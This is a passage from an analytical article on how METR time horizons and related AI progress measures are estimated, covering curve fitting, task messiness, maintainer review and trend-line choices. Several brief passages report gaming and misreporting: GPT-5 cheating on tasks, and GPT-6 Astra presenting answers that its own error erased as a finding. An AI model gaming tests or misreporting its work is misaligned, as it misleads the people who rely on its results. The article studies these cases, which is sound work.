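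Kwa and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in 2025 by varying the strength of the penalty 20-fold, and concluded that their trend was not sensitive to it. That conclusion was reasonable when the best model had a horizon under two hours and the suite contained plenty of harder tasks. Within a year, the same setting caused a 20% error because newer models' horizons were closer to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

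### Other curves for the same results

Barry then fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. Some keep the logistic shape but limit the influence of failures on easy tasks, for example by capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Others use a shape with thicker tails, which allows for occasional failures on short tasks. Others use a Weibull curve from survival analysis, with the agent's failure counted as a death. The most flexible alternatives smooth the observed success rates.

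For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. These are the horizons from four of them, worked back from Barry's published adjustments:

| Success curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 1 h 17 min | 9 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 h 8 min | 10 |
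| Logistic, same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 1 h 36 min | 5 |

Barry compared the curves by testing how well each one predicts results left out of the fit. He removed one family of tasks from a model's record, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every family and every model.

The logistic curve with a common slope predicted best on both of Barry's measures of error. He had started from the idea that if METR was going to pull models' slopes towards any value, it should be their average. Predictions kept improving as he pulled the slopes more strongly towards the average, until every model had the same slope. The differences between models' slopes in METR's own fit therefore seem to be mostly noise.

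Nguyen and Fithian replicated this result. They compared the two versions using four measures of accuracy, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and the common slope scored better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the direct measure of accuracy for the 50% horizon, with all tasks weighted equally.

Gulyas reports that the free curve also predicts better than METR's, with 8% lower squared error. Barry also tried isotonic regression but does not list it among the methods that came close to the best. The two may have split the tasks into fitting and test sets differently. If similar tasks end up in both sets, a flexible curve's predictions look more accurate than they would on tasks unlike those it was fitted to.

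The common slope would be a good default for METR, but it would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by half a doubling. If GPT-4's horizon stayed the same, the doubling time between the two models would be about 7% longer. The 80% trend would also stop being a check, because with one slope for every model it must have the same doubling time as the 50% trend.

Some of the disagreement between the curves comes from noisy task lengths. After Barry corrected for that noise, the estimates for Opus 4.6 from all four curves in the table were between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. The common-slope estimate hardly changed, while the other three fell by more than a third. An analyst who used the common slope and also applied the full noise correction measured on METR's curve would therefore make much of the same correction twice.

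### When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Moss, whose outside reanalysis gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet two different 80% horizons, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Moss argues that this makes "80% success" ambiguous, because it could refer to a task of average difficulty (the "typical" horizon) or a randomly picked task (the "marginal" horizon). The two horizons are the same at 50%, where easier tasks make up for harder ones. They differ at 80% because the agent's success rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points on easier tasks but can fall much further on harder ones.

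For example, an agent might face three tasks of the same length, with a curve slope $\beta$ of 0.6. It has an 80% chance of success on the task of average difficulty, 94% on the one that is one standard deviation easier, and 51% on the one that is one standard deviation harder. Its average chance is 75%, so this length is too long to be the agent's marginal 80% horizon.

Moss thinks the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's figure is closer to the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes, while Moss estimates a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. If Moss is right, METR overstated what this model can do reliably by a factor of almost 20.

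Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed in a reply that the marginal definition is the correct one, but argued that METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to every task of a given length, easy and hard alike, so the variation in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon without further adjustment. An analyst has to average over difficulty explicitly only in a model like Moss's, which gives each task its own difficulty.

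Barry seems to be right about this. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the horizon using the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, which is the marginal version. A logistic regression on task length estimates that average directly. The definition therefore rules out a large gap caused only by METR ignoring differences in difficulty, though the logistic curve may still have the wrong shape at 80%.

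The size of Moss's gap is also hard to explain by the spread in difficulty alone. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of about an hour and every task has an equally steep curve, a spread of 4.7 would reduce the 80% horizon from 21 minutes to about 11, not to 0.8. A horizon of 11 minutes is fairly close to METR's 15. Moss's model also lets the steepness vary from task to task, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

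Barry had built a similar model and averaged over difficulty in the same way, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He thought his data selection explained part of the increase, since his 50% horizons were often higher too. He guessed that Moss's figures were low because Moss's model treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Two careful analyses of similar data therefore put the 80% horizon at about a twentieth of METR's figure and at twice that figure, though for different models. At 50%, the definitions agree and the reasonable curves stay within a factor of 1.5, which is a good reason to keep 50% as the headline threshold.

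### Why there is no 99% horizon

Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model, but the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives 19 seconds and the curve with the common slope gives about two minutes. A curve that capped success at 98% would give no 99% horizon.

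Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths. The number has to be about that large because a model that fails 1% of tasks would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time, and 100 in a row more than a third of the time. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Dividing that range into eight bands, each covering a roughly fourfold increase in length, would take 2,400 tasks.

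The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% have a broken scoring function or unfair instructions, even a perfect model scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. Kwa therefore wants the share of faulty tasks to be far below 1%. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed or changed 68 of the original 170 tasks, mostly because of faults.

Task diversity matters because rare failures may be concentrated in particular kinds of work, which a suite of 300 similar tasks could easily miss. METR adds on its results page that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take.

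METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That may be true, but they are alike largely because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Failures that happen once in a hundred attempts may result from something like a misread instruction, rather than the lack of skill behind failures at the 50% horizon, and METR's data don't show how quickly these rare failures are becoming less common.

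## Messy tasks and how success is scored

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR acknowledges on its results page that in most jobs, people have to deal with one another and a program can't score their work. This messiness could make real work harder for an AI than a METR task of the same length. An AI could also pass an automatic test with work that an employer would reject.

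### Rating tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors that they expected to make real work harder than test tasks. A task gets one point for each factor it has, such as limited resources, a novel situation, surroundings that change while the agent works, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The researchers rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks but not the very short SWAA ones.

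One of the suite's eight-hour tasks is tidy in most of these respects. The agent has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 while keeping all its functions, and it can time the tool after every change to measure its progress. Someone writing a research paper has no such measure and may find out only months later that the question was a poor one. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15 points for messiness, depending on the details. The tasks they rated averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8.

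Among tasks of the same length, each extra messiness point lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Doubling a task's length had a similar effect, which a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* put at 7.6 percentage points for the tasks outside SWAA. By this measure, a task with 8 messiness points is about as hard as one of average messiness that takes people 30 times as long. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length, though.

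Kwa and colleagues also read through failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 attempts, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts and GPT-4 in 8, but o1's failures were on harder tasks. The researchers noticed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given.

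### Whether the messier tasks improved as fast

If messiness lowers every horizon by the same factor, it does not change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues tested this by splitting the rated tasks into a messier and a tidier group. Success rates were lower in the messier group but rose at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau.

This is useful evidence, but the test could have missed a large difference. The two groups came from 104 tasks, or about 52 each if the split was even. The earliest models could do almost none of them, so the comparison covers only about two years of progress.

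METR's confidence intervals give a rough idea of how precisely the trends on tidier and messier tasks can be compared. For models since 2023, TH1 gave a doubling time of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. That is 2.2 doublings a year, give or take about 0.55. Splitting the tasks in half widens the margin for each trend, and comparing the two trends widens it again, to about 1.1 doublings a year. Even if the doubling time were 130 days on the tidier tasks and 220 days on the messier ones, the difference could still be due to noise.

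The messier group was also not very messy. Its highest messiness score was 8 points, below the range for writing a research paper. A program graded the models' work on every task in both groups, so neither group can show how fast models improve at work that only a person can judge.

Splitting tasks by messiness also leaves out the possibility that long projects are messier than short ones. A one-hour job usually has a clear goal, while a month-long project often involves other people and a goal that changes along the way. Suppose each doubling in the length of real work adds $r$ points of messiness, beyond whatever increase METR's own tasks already have. If a point is as costly as a doubling of length, a model has to improve by $1+r$ doublings to handle real work that is twice as long. The doubling time on real work is then

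$$D_{\text{real}} = (1+r)\,D$$

where $D$ is the doubling time on METR's tasks. With $r = 0.5$, METR's 3.6 months becomes 5.4. Going from one hour to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, so this would mean that month-long projects have about four more points of messiness than one-hour jobs. That seems entirely plausible. Kwa and colleagues could have found identical trends in their two groups even if it were true, because all their tasks were fairly tidy.

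### When people judge the code

Different judges can reach different results on the same task. The agent that speeds up the trading tool passes METR's test if the tool is fast enough and still works, even if no programmer could understand the new code. Some agents also pass by cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that automated monitoring caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating.

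METR published its first direct comparison of the two kinds of scoring in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' own tests on 38% of the tasks, or about seven. METR's researchers then reviewed the code the way a project's maintainers would when deciding whether to accept it, and found none of it ready to use as is. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules.

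With only 18 tasks, an observed acceptance rate of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as 15%. The zero rate also understates how useful the code was, because accept-or-reject scoring gives no credit for partly finished work. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix the code that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task takes.

METR published a larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

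Without the control group, a reader might blame the models for rejections that a human contributor would also have faced. The comparison still slightly disadvantages the models, because they got one try, while a human contributor can normally revise the code after getting comments from the maintainers.

### What stricter scoring does to the trend

In the same study, approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considered this result much shakier than the gap between the two. Even if it is right, it need not mean that horizons grow more slowly under stricter scoring.

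Suppose maintainers accept a fixed share $s$ of the code that passes the tests, whatever the length of the task. The success rate under stricter scoring is then $s\,p(t)$, where $p(t)$ is the ordinary success curve, and it reaches 50% where

$$p(t) = \frac{0.5}{s}$$

If maintainers accept 80% of passing code, the stricter horizon is the task length at which the agent passes the tests 62.5% of the time. With a curve slope of 0.6, that is a bit over half the ordinary horizon. This ratio is the same for every model, so the doubling time does not change. But on a fixed set of tasks, a 40-point rise in the test score becomes a 32-point rise in the approval rate. The approval rate would therefore rise more slowly in percentage points even if stricter scoring lowered the horizon without changing its growth rate.

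If maintainers accept only half of the passing code, the approval rate stays below 50% at every task length, so the model has no 50% horizon. METR could still use a lower threshold, but the example shows that a horizon can be a poor measure when some failures are unrelated to task length.

Stricter scoring changes the slope if the accepted share $s$ changes as models improve. The share could rise as developers train models to write cleaner code, and horizons would then grow faster under stricter scoring than METR's do. It could also fall as models attempt larger code changes, which give a reviewer more to object to. METR's two studies cover too short a period and too few projects to show whether $s$ is rising or falling.

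### METR's judgment tasks and Epoch's own work

METR has since moved further from tasks that a program can score. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one that used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Two months later, Kinniment and colleagues published results on AI research skills. In one of the tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

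Rating arguments requires judgment, but once people have rated them, a program can compare a model's ratings with theirs. Developers could probably train models on such ratings much as they do on coding tests. By contrast, when the task is to design a new AI evaluation, METR's staff have to read each proposal and decide whether they would use it. No model produced a useful design.

Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

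In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that would apply to a human employee's work. They count this as failure, because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes. One mistake would have been easy to miss. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

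A second round in November again tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for employees.

These results provide a good deal of information about the level of ability but very little about how fast it is improving, because an all-or-nothing standard can hide years of progress. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it would succeed on 35% of such tasks, and at 95%, on 60%. Real requirements are not independent, but the success rate follows a similar pattern, staying near zero for a long time and then rising quickly.

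Epoch's choice of tasks adds to this effect. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. This makes sense if the aim is to find what models still can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready for the job. To measure a trend, Epoch would need to keep the old tasks and report the share that models have mastered.

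### Is real work a year behind, or falling further behind?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues most directly that the headline trends mislead. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how well their models do on internal work. Naam finds that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicted.

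A gap like this could well widen, since developers can more easily train models on work that a program can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

Naam's METR-style horizons, however, come from estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons, not from direct measurements. One of these estimates puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's must be about 12 minutes. But Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the longest *50%* horizon of any public model was 27 hours. Since 80% horizons are usually five to ten times shorter, the corresponding 80% horizon would be roughly 3 to 5 hours. That is still 13 to 27 times OpenAI's figure, but much less than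 133. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons on OpenAI's real work would lag those on METR's tasks by 13 to 17 months.

Part of the remaining gap may come from tasks that no model could do, which METR tries to keep out of its suite. Naam lists this objection among the responses to his article. If 15% of a company's requests are impossible as stated, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve slope of 0.6, this alone would reduce its 80% horizon to a fifth of its length.

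OpenAI's figures are also the best evidence against a widening gap. In November 2026, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The log-odds of success therefore rose by about 0.15 a month. If task length affects success as much as it does on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon on this work doubled about every four months, close to METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI's very short 80% horizon suggests that length has less effect on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, which would put the doubling time under three months.

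This fits poorly with the idea that progress is much slower on real work than on benchmarks. It fits better with Naam's finding about the 80% horizon, since agents can get much better at three-hour tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. On the evidence so far, the headline figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, but they may not overstate how fast it is improving.

OpenAI did not use a fixed set of tasks. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code that serves models. If researchers had learned to delegate more monitoring and less of this coding, the overall success rate could have doubled without any improvement in the models. Researchers may also have started to give the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, in which case the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

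## Which models and dates enter the trend line

METR fits each model's success curve without using its release date. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, nothing in that step forces the horizons to grow exponentially. Release dates matter only when METR fits a trend line to the horizons. METR then has to decide when the line starts, which models to include, and whether the line is straight. Each model's horizon also depends on how METR ran the model.

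### Where the line starts

METR's January 2026 data give very different rates for three start dates:

| Start of the line | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Starting the trend line in 2019 assumes that one rate of growth has held since GPT-2. Starting it in 2023 leaves out models older than GPT-4, on the view that they are of little use for estimating current progress. Starting it in 2024 assumes that the rate changed at about that time. People picked 2024 after they had seen horizons grow faster, which favours a steep line.

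Much of the gap between 131 and 89 days comes from a quiet spell in 2023, between two versions of GPT-4 with almost the same horizon. The effect is easy to see by measuring growth up to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, from four different models:

| Starting model | Days to Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | 986 | 6.5 | 151 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 (3.6 minutes) | 749 | 6.5 | 116 days |
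| GPT-4o, May 2024 (5 minutes) | 560 | 6.0 | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | 273 | 2.4 | 113 days |

Starting the trend line eight months later, which leaves out a period of almost no progress, cuts the doubling time by nearly a quarter. The horizon grew fastest between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every 80 days. Growth then slowed somewhat, so those nine months account for much of the steepness of a line that starts in 2024.

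Most of that climb lies in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. They conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the 2024 speed-up may therefore reflect models passing through this easier range. It probably doesn't explain all of the speed-up, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range, and from there to Opus 4.5 the horizon still doubled about twice as fast as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

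Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split the record by calendar year and put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024, compared with 210 historically. Both yearly figures are longer than the 109 days that TH1 gave for models since 2024. Greenblatt was writing in August, before Opus 4.5, but the choice of starting date may also contribute. A line fitted to releases starts at the first release of the period, so it leaves out the time before that release. On 1 January 2024, the best model was still the later GPT-4. Counting from that day instead of from GPT-4o's release gives a doubling time of 107 days instead of 93.

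### Which models the line passes through

METR draws its trend through models that had the longest horizon when they came out. On TH1, that was 17 of the 33 models it had measured. For TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of them record-holders. METR says it left out the others because some were no longer available, some (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) would have needed large scaffold changes, and some were so far behind the frontier at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

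The record rule suits questions about the best AI available, but noise partly decides which models qualify. On TH1.1, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, with an interval of 74 to 201. Claude Opus 4, released five weeks later, has a horizon of 101 minutes (58 to 170), so it is not on the line, though it could easily have qualified with a different draw of tasks. Models with overestimated horizons are also more likely to set records, which pushes the line up. This also makes the line steeper if the newest horizons are the noisiest, as they have been.

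METR's January announcement lists TH1 horizons for ten models from 2025, which is enough to try out some alternatives. These are the doubling times from a straight-line fit to different selections:

| Models from 2025 in the fit | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 150 days |
| Record-holders only | 7 | 147 days |
| Record-holders that METR re-estimated for TH1.1 | 4 | 124 days |
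| Record-holders without Opus 4.5 | 6 | 179 days |

Using all ten models instead of only the record-holders hardly changes the slope, mainly because all ten were close to the frontier. METR has also tested weaker models, including some from DeepSeek and Qwen. A trend line that also included those would depend on how many of them METR happened to test.

Leaving out record-holders matters much more. The four-model fit uses the same TH1 horizons as the seven-model fit but omits Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All three fell below a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, so dropping them makes progress look faster. Dropping Opus 4.5 instead makes progress look much slower. The choice of models matters less over a longer period. For models since 2023, METR's TH1 line gives a doubling time of 165 days, and a line through six of the record-holders gives 172.

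A single new model is weak evidence about the trend. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on-trend. That range spans 2.2 doublings, or more than nine months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so a model could be several months ahead of or behind the trend and still look on-trend.

### Models that are missing from the chart

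METR warns on its results page that readers should not treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and gives priority to models it needs to test for risk assessments. It publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. After the May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

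Leaving out a model changes the slope only if that model would have been far from the trend line. It can also make an advance look late. If METR skips a model that reaches ten hours in March and measures the next one in June, the chart shows the frontier passing ten hours three months after it did.

A point on the chart may represent a different version of a model from the one people are using. According to Barry, METR tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, saved before training was finished, that seems to have been notably less capable than the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. METR labels the point "early", but a reader who takes it as the launched model's time horizon will underestimate what was available in April.

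The chart also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. Kinniment and colleagues cover only public models in their November update. If the best internal model is always three months ahead of the best public one, the doubling time is unaffected, but every date on the chart is three months late. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best internal model's horizon would be about 1.8 times that of the best public model.

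A change in how far internal models are ahead of public ones would alter the slope of the public trend line. Suppose internal models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, and their lead grows from one month to four over a year. Public models would then make only nine months' worth of progress that year, and their time horizons would double every 4.8 months. If companies instead started releasing models sooner after developing them, the public trend would overstate the pace of internal progress while the lead shrank.

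Outsiders struggle to find out how large the lead is. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

### How METR runs the models

A model's horizon also depends on its scaffold. Epoch AI's page on *METR Time Horizons* says METR used one standard scaffold for most models but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses among several scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. Another, Triframe, consults an advisor before every action.

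Models that developers have trained to work with their own software might perform worse in METR's scaffolds. METR (2026) tested this by measuring the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither agent outperformed METR's default scaffolds. This addresses the concern for those two models, but it doesn't show how much a better scaffold might have helped older ones.

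In January 2026, METR moved from Vivaria, its in-house testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

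All the Inspect results are within the original confidence intervals, but METR notes that this is a lenient test because those intervals allow for a change of tasks. GPT-4o and o3 had higher success rates under Vivaria, by a statistically significant margin, and METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or the prompts.

A straight-line fit to these five models gives a doubling time of 122 days with the Vivaria horizons and 105 days with the Inspect ones, mostly because GPT-4o, the oldest model, did worse under Inspect. That 14% drop is larger than any change ErnestScribbler got by treating human times differently. But five models are too few to show that Inspect generally makes progress look faster, and some of the change must be due to chance differences between runs. METR also compared the two systems on the TH1.1 tasks, using GPT-4o,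 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and found very little difference. For example, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 minutes under Inspect.

METR also limits the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and time an agent can use on each task, and checks after the runs whether the limits were high enough. This avoids failing a model merely because it ran out of budget, but METR therefore doesn't hold spending constant. If newer models can make good use of far more computation than older ones, some of the growth in horizons comes from spending more per task. A trend at a fixed budget would then be slower, and would better suit an employer with a fixed budget. METR's version is more useful for judging risk, which requires knowing what a model can do when someone pays for the computation.

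How cheating is scored matters most for models that cheat often. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. On TH1, each additional one-to-four-hour task a model solved lengthened its horizon by about 10%, so turning three such successes into failures would shorten it by about a quarter. Scoring a cheating run as a success would credit the model with work it did not do, but scoring it as a failure may be too strict if the model could have solved the task honestly. If newer models cheat more, scoring these runs as failures makes the trend less steep.

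### A straight line, a bend or a curve

METR fits a single exponential, which appears as a straight line on its logarithmic chart. It also considered an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, but rejected it for two reasons. The data show no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

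The straight line underestimated growth in the first models released after METR published it. Kwa wrote in his note for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. That is a doubling every 3.5 months. The original trend, with a doubling every seven months, predicted 2.4-fold growth. Either the rate had already changed by then, or growth had been speeding up all along.

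Moss tried to tell such possibilities apart using the TH1.1 data up to GPT-5.2. He modelled the growth of AI ability over time as a straight line, two upward curves (a quadratic and a power law), and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. A METR researcher objected that TH1.1 leaves out the models from before GPT-4, which the shapes other than the straight line would probably fit badly. Moss added those models and got much the same result, though he noted a visible bend that a smooth trend does not fit well.

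Even slight curvature in the trend can change a forecast. Suppose the doubling time falls steadily from 5.4 months to 3.6 between March 2023 and December 2025, with an average rate equal to METR's 131 days. Over that period, the curve stays within about 20% of the best straight line. That difference is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end is 2.3 times the estimate. If both trends continue for another three years, the curve will be 13 times as high as the line.

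In Moss's own forecasts of when AI will reach a 125-year horizon, the shape of the trend line affects the date more than the choice between his two definitions of 80% success, which changes it by 20 months. Under the stricter definition, replacing the exponential with an equal mix of the two accelerating curves moves the date forward by about 40 months, from August 2034 to about April 2031.

However, Moss's test may not be very sensitive to the shape of the trend. His model lets each AI be somewhat better or worse than the trend predicts, and most of the data are results on individual tasks. The model can estimate an AI's ability from its other results, so the trend's shape has little effect on how well it predicts one more. A harder test is to fit a trend to early AIs and predict the results of later ones.

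Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight trends and four measures of ability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from maths benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. The trends included a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate in different ways. The procedure was:

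1. Fit every trend to the earliest models, enough to give each one at least four or five data points.
2. Predict all the later results and record the errors, using those for the next six months as the main measure.
3. Add the next result to the data, fit the trends again and repeat.

Epoch AI also tried four ways of choosing the data, and its main conclusions were the same with all four. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either held flat until the next record or raised smoothly towards it. The smooth version prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

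There was strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and maths had sped up compared with a straight line since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. METR's 131-day doubling time would therefore be an average of a slow period and a fast one, which makes it a poor forecast even if progress never speeds up again.

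Epoch AI could not establish that the trend had a break rather than a smooth acceleration. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, and dropping a single result could sometimes change which trend fit best. After a break, progress continues at the new rate, while on an accelerating curve the rate keeps rising. Epoch AI also cautions that around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The line for reasoning models may reflect any of these changes.

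WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting its results best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found that one curve fits the horizons from June 2023 to February 2026 remarkably well. Models on WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so they may benefit less from the training that sped up progress on other benchmarks. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

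The agreement between the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability*, an EA Forum post, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons may come from a shared measurement flaw, because people design benchmarks around what current models can do. All three measures also rely heavily on programming and maths, so Epoch AI's result is weaker evidence that AI ability as a whole is improving faster.

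### Whether the fast pace was temporary

The online post *METR Time Horizons* accepted the speed-up in early 2026 and estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. It attributed the pace partly to reinforcement learning. Developers had been using little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets, it could grow only as fast as those budgets. The post predicted that progress would start slowing in 2026 and that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027.

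A commenter thought that the 80% horizons had risen quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope, and that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2, despite its startling 50% horizon. But flaws in the fitted curve distorted Opus 4.6's results at both thresholds so much that neither trend was a reliable guide at that point.

Evidence since then suggests that progress has not slowed. On TH2, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace that the post expected not to last. Comparing the longest horizon on TH2 with Opus 4.5's horizon a year earlier would suggest a slower pace, about five months per doubling, but that comparison mixes two suites, so the trend within TH2 is better evidence. However, a trend line that includes older models would be slow to show a change in the last few months.

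METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the company's progress has sped up again. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mowshowitz reports METR's broader conclusion that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period already includes most of the reasoning-model era, so this would be an additional acceleration after the one Epoch AI found.

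METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. If METR is right, the post could have been correct that the boost from reinforcement learning would fade but wrong about the overall pace, because AI's contribution to research replaced that boost. The post forecast a full return to seven months in 2027, so that part remains open. But the slowdown it expected to begin in 2026 had not appeared in METR's horizons or the ECI by November of that year.

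## Composite indices and the choice of benchmarks

How fast AI seems to improve on the ECI also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and whose scores it uses.

### How the index places a model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It adapts item response theory, which comes from educational testing, and its core is one equation:

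$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

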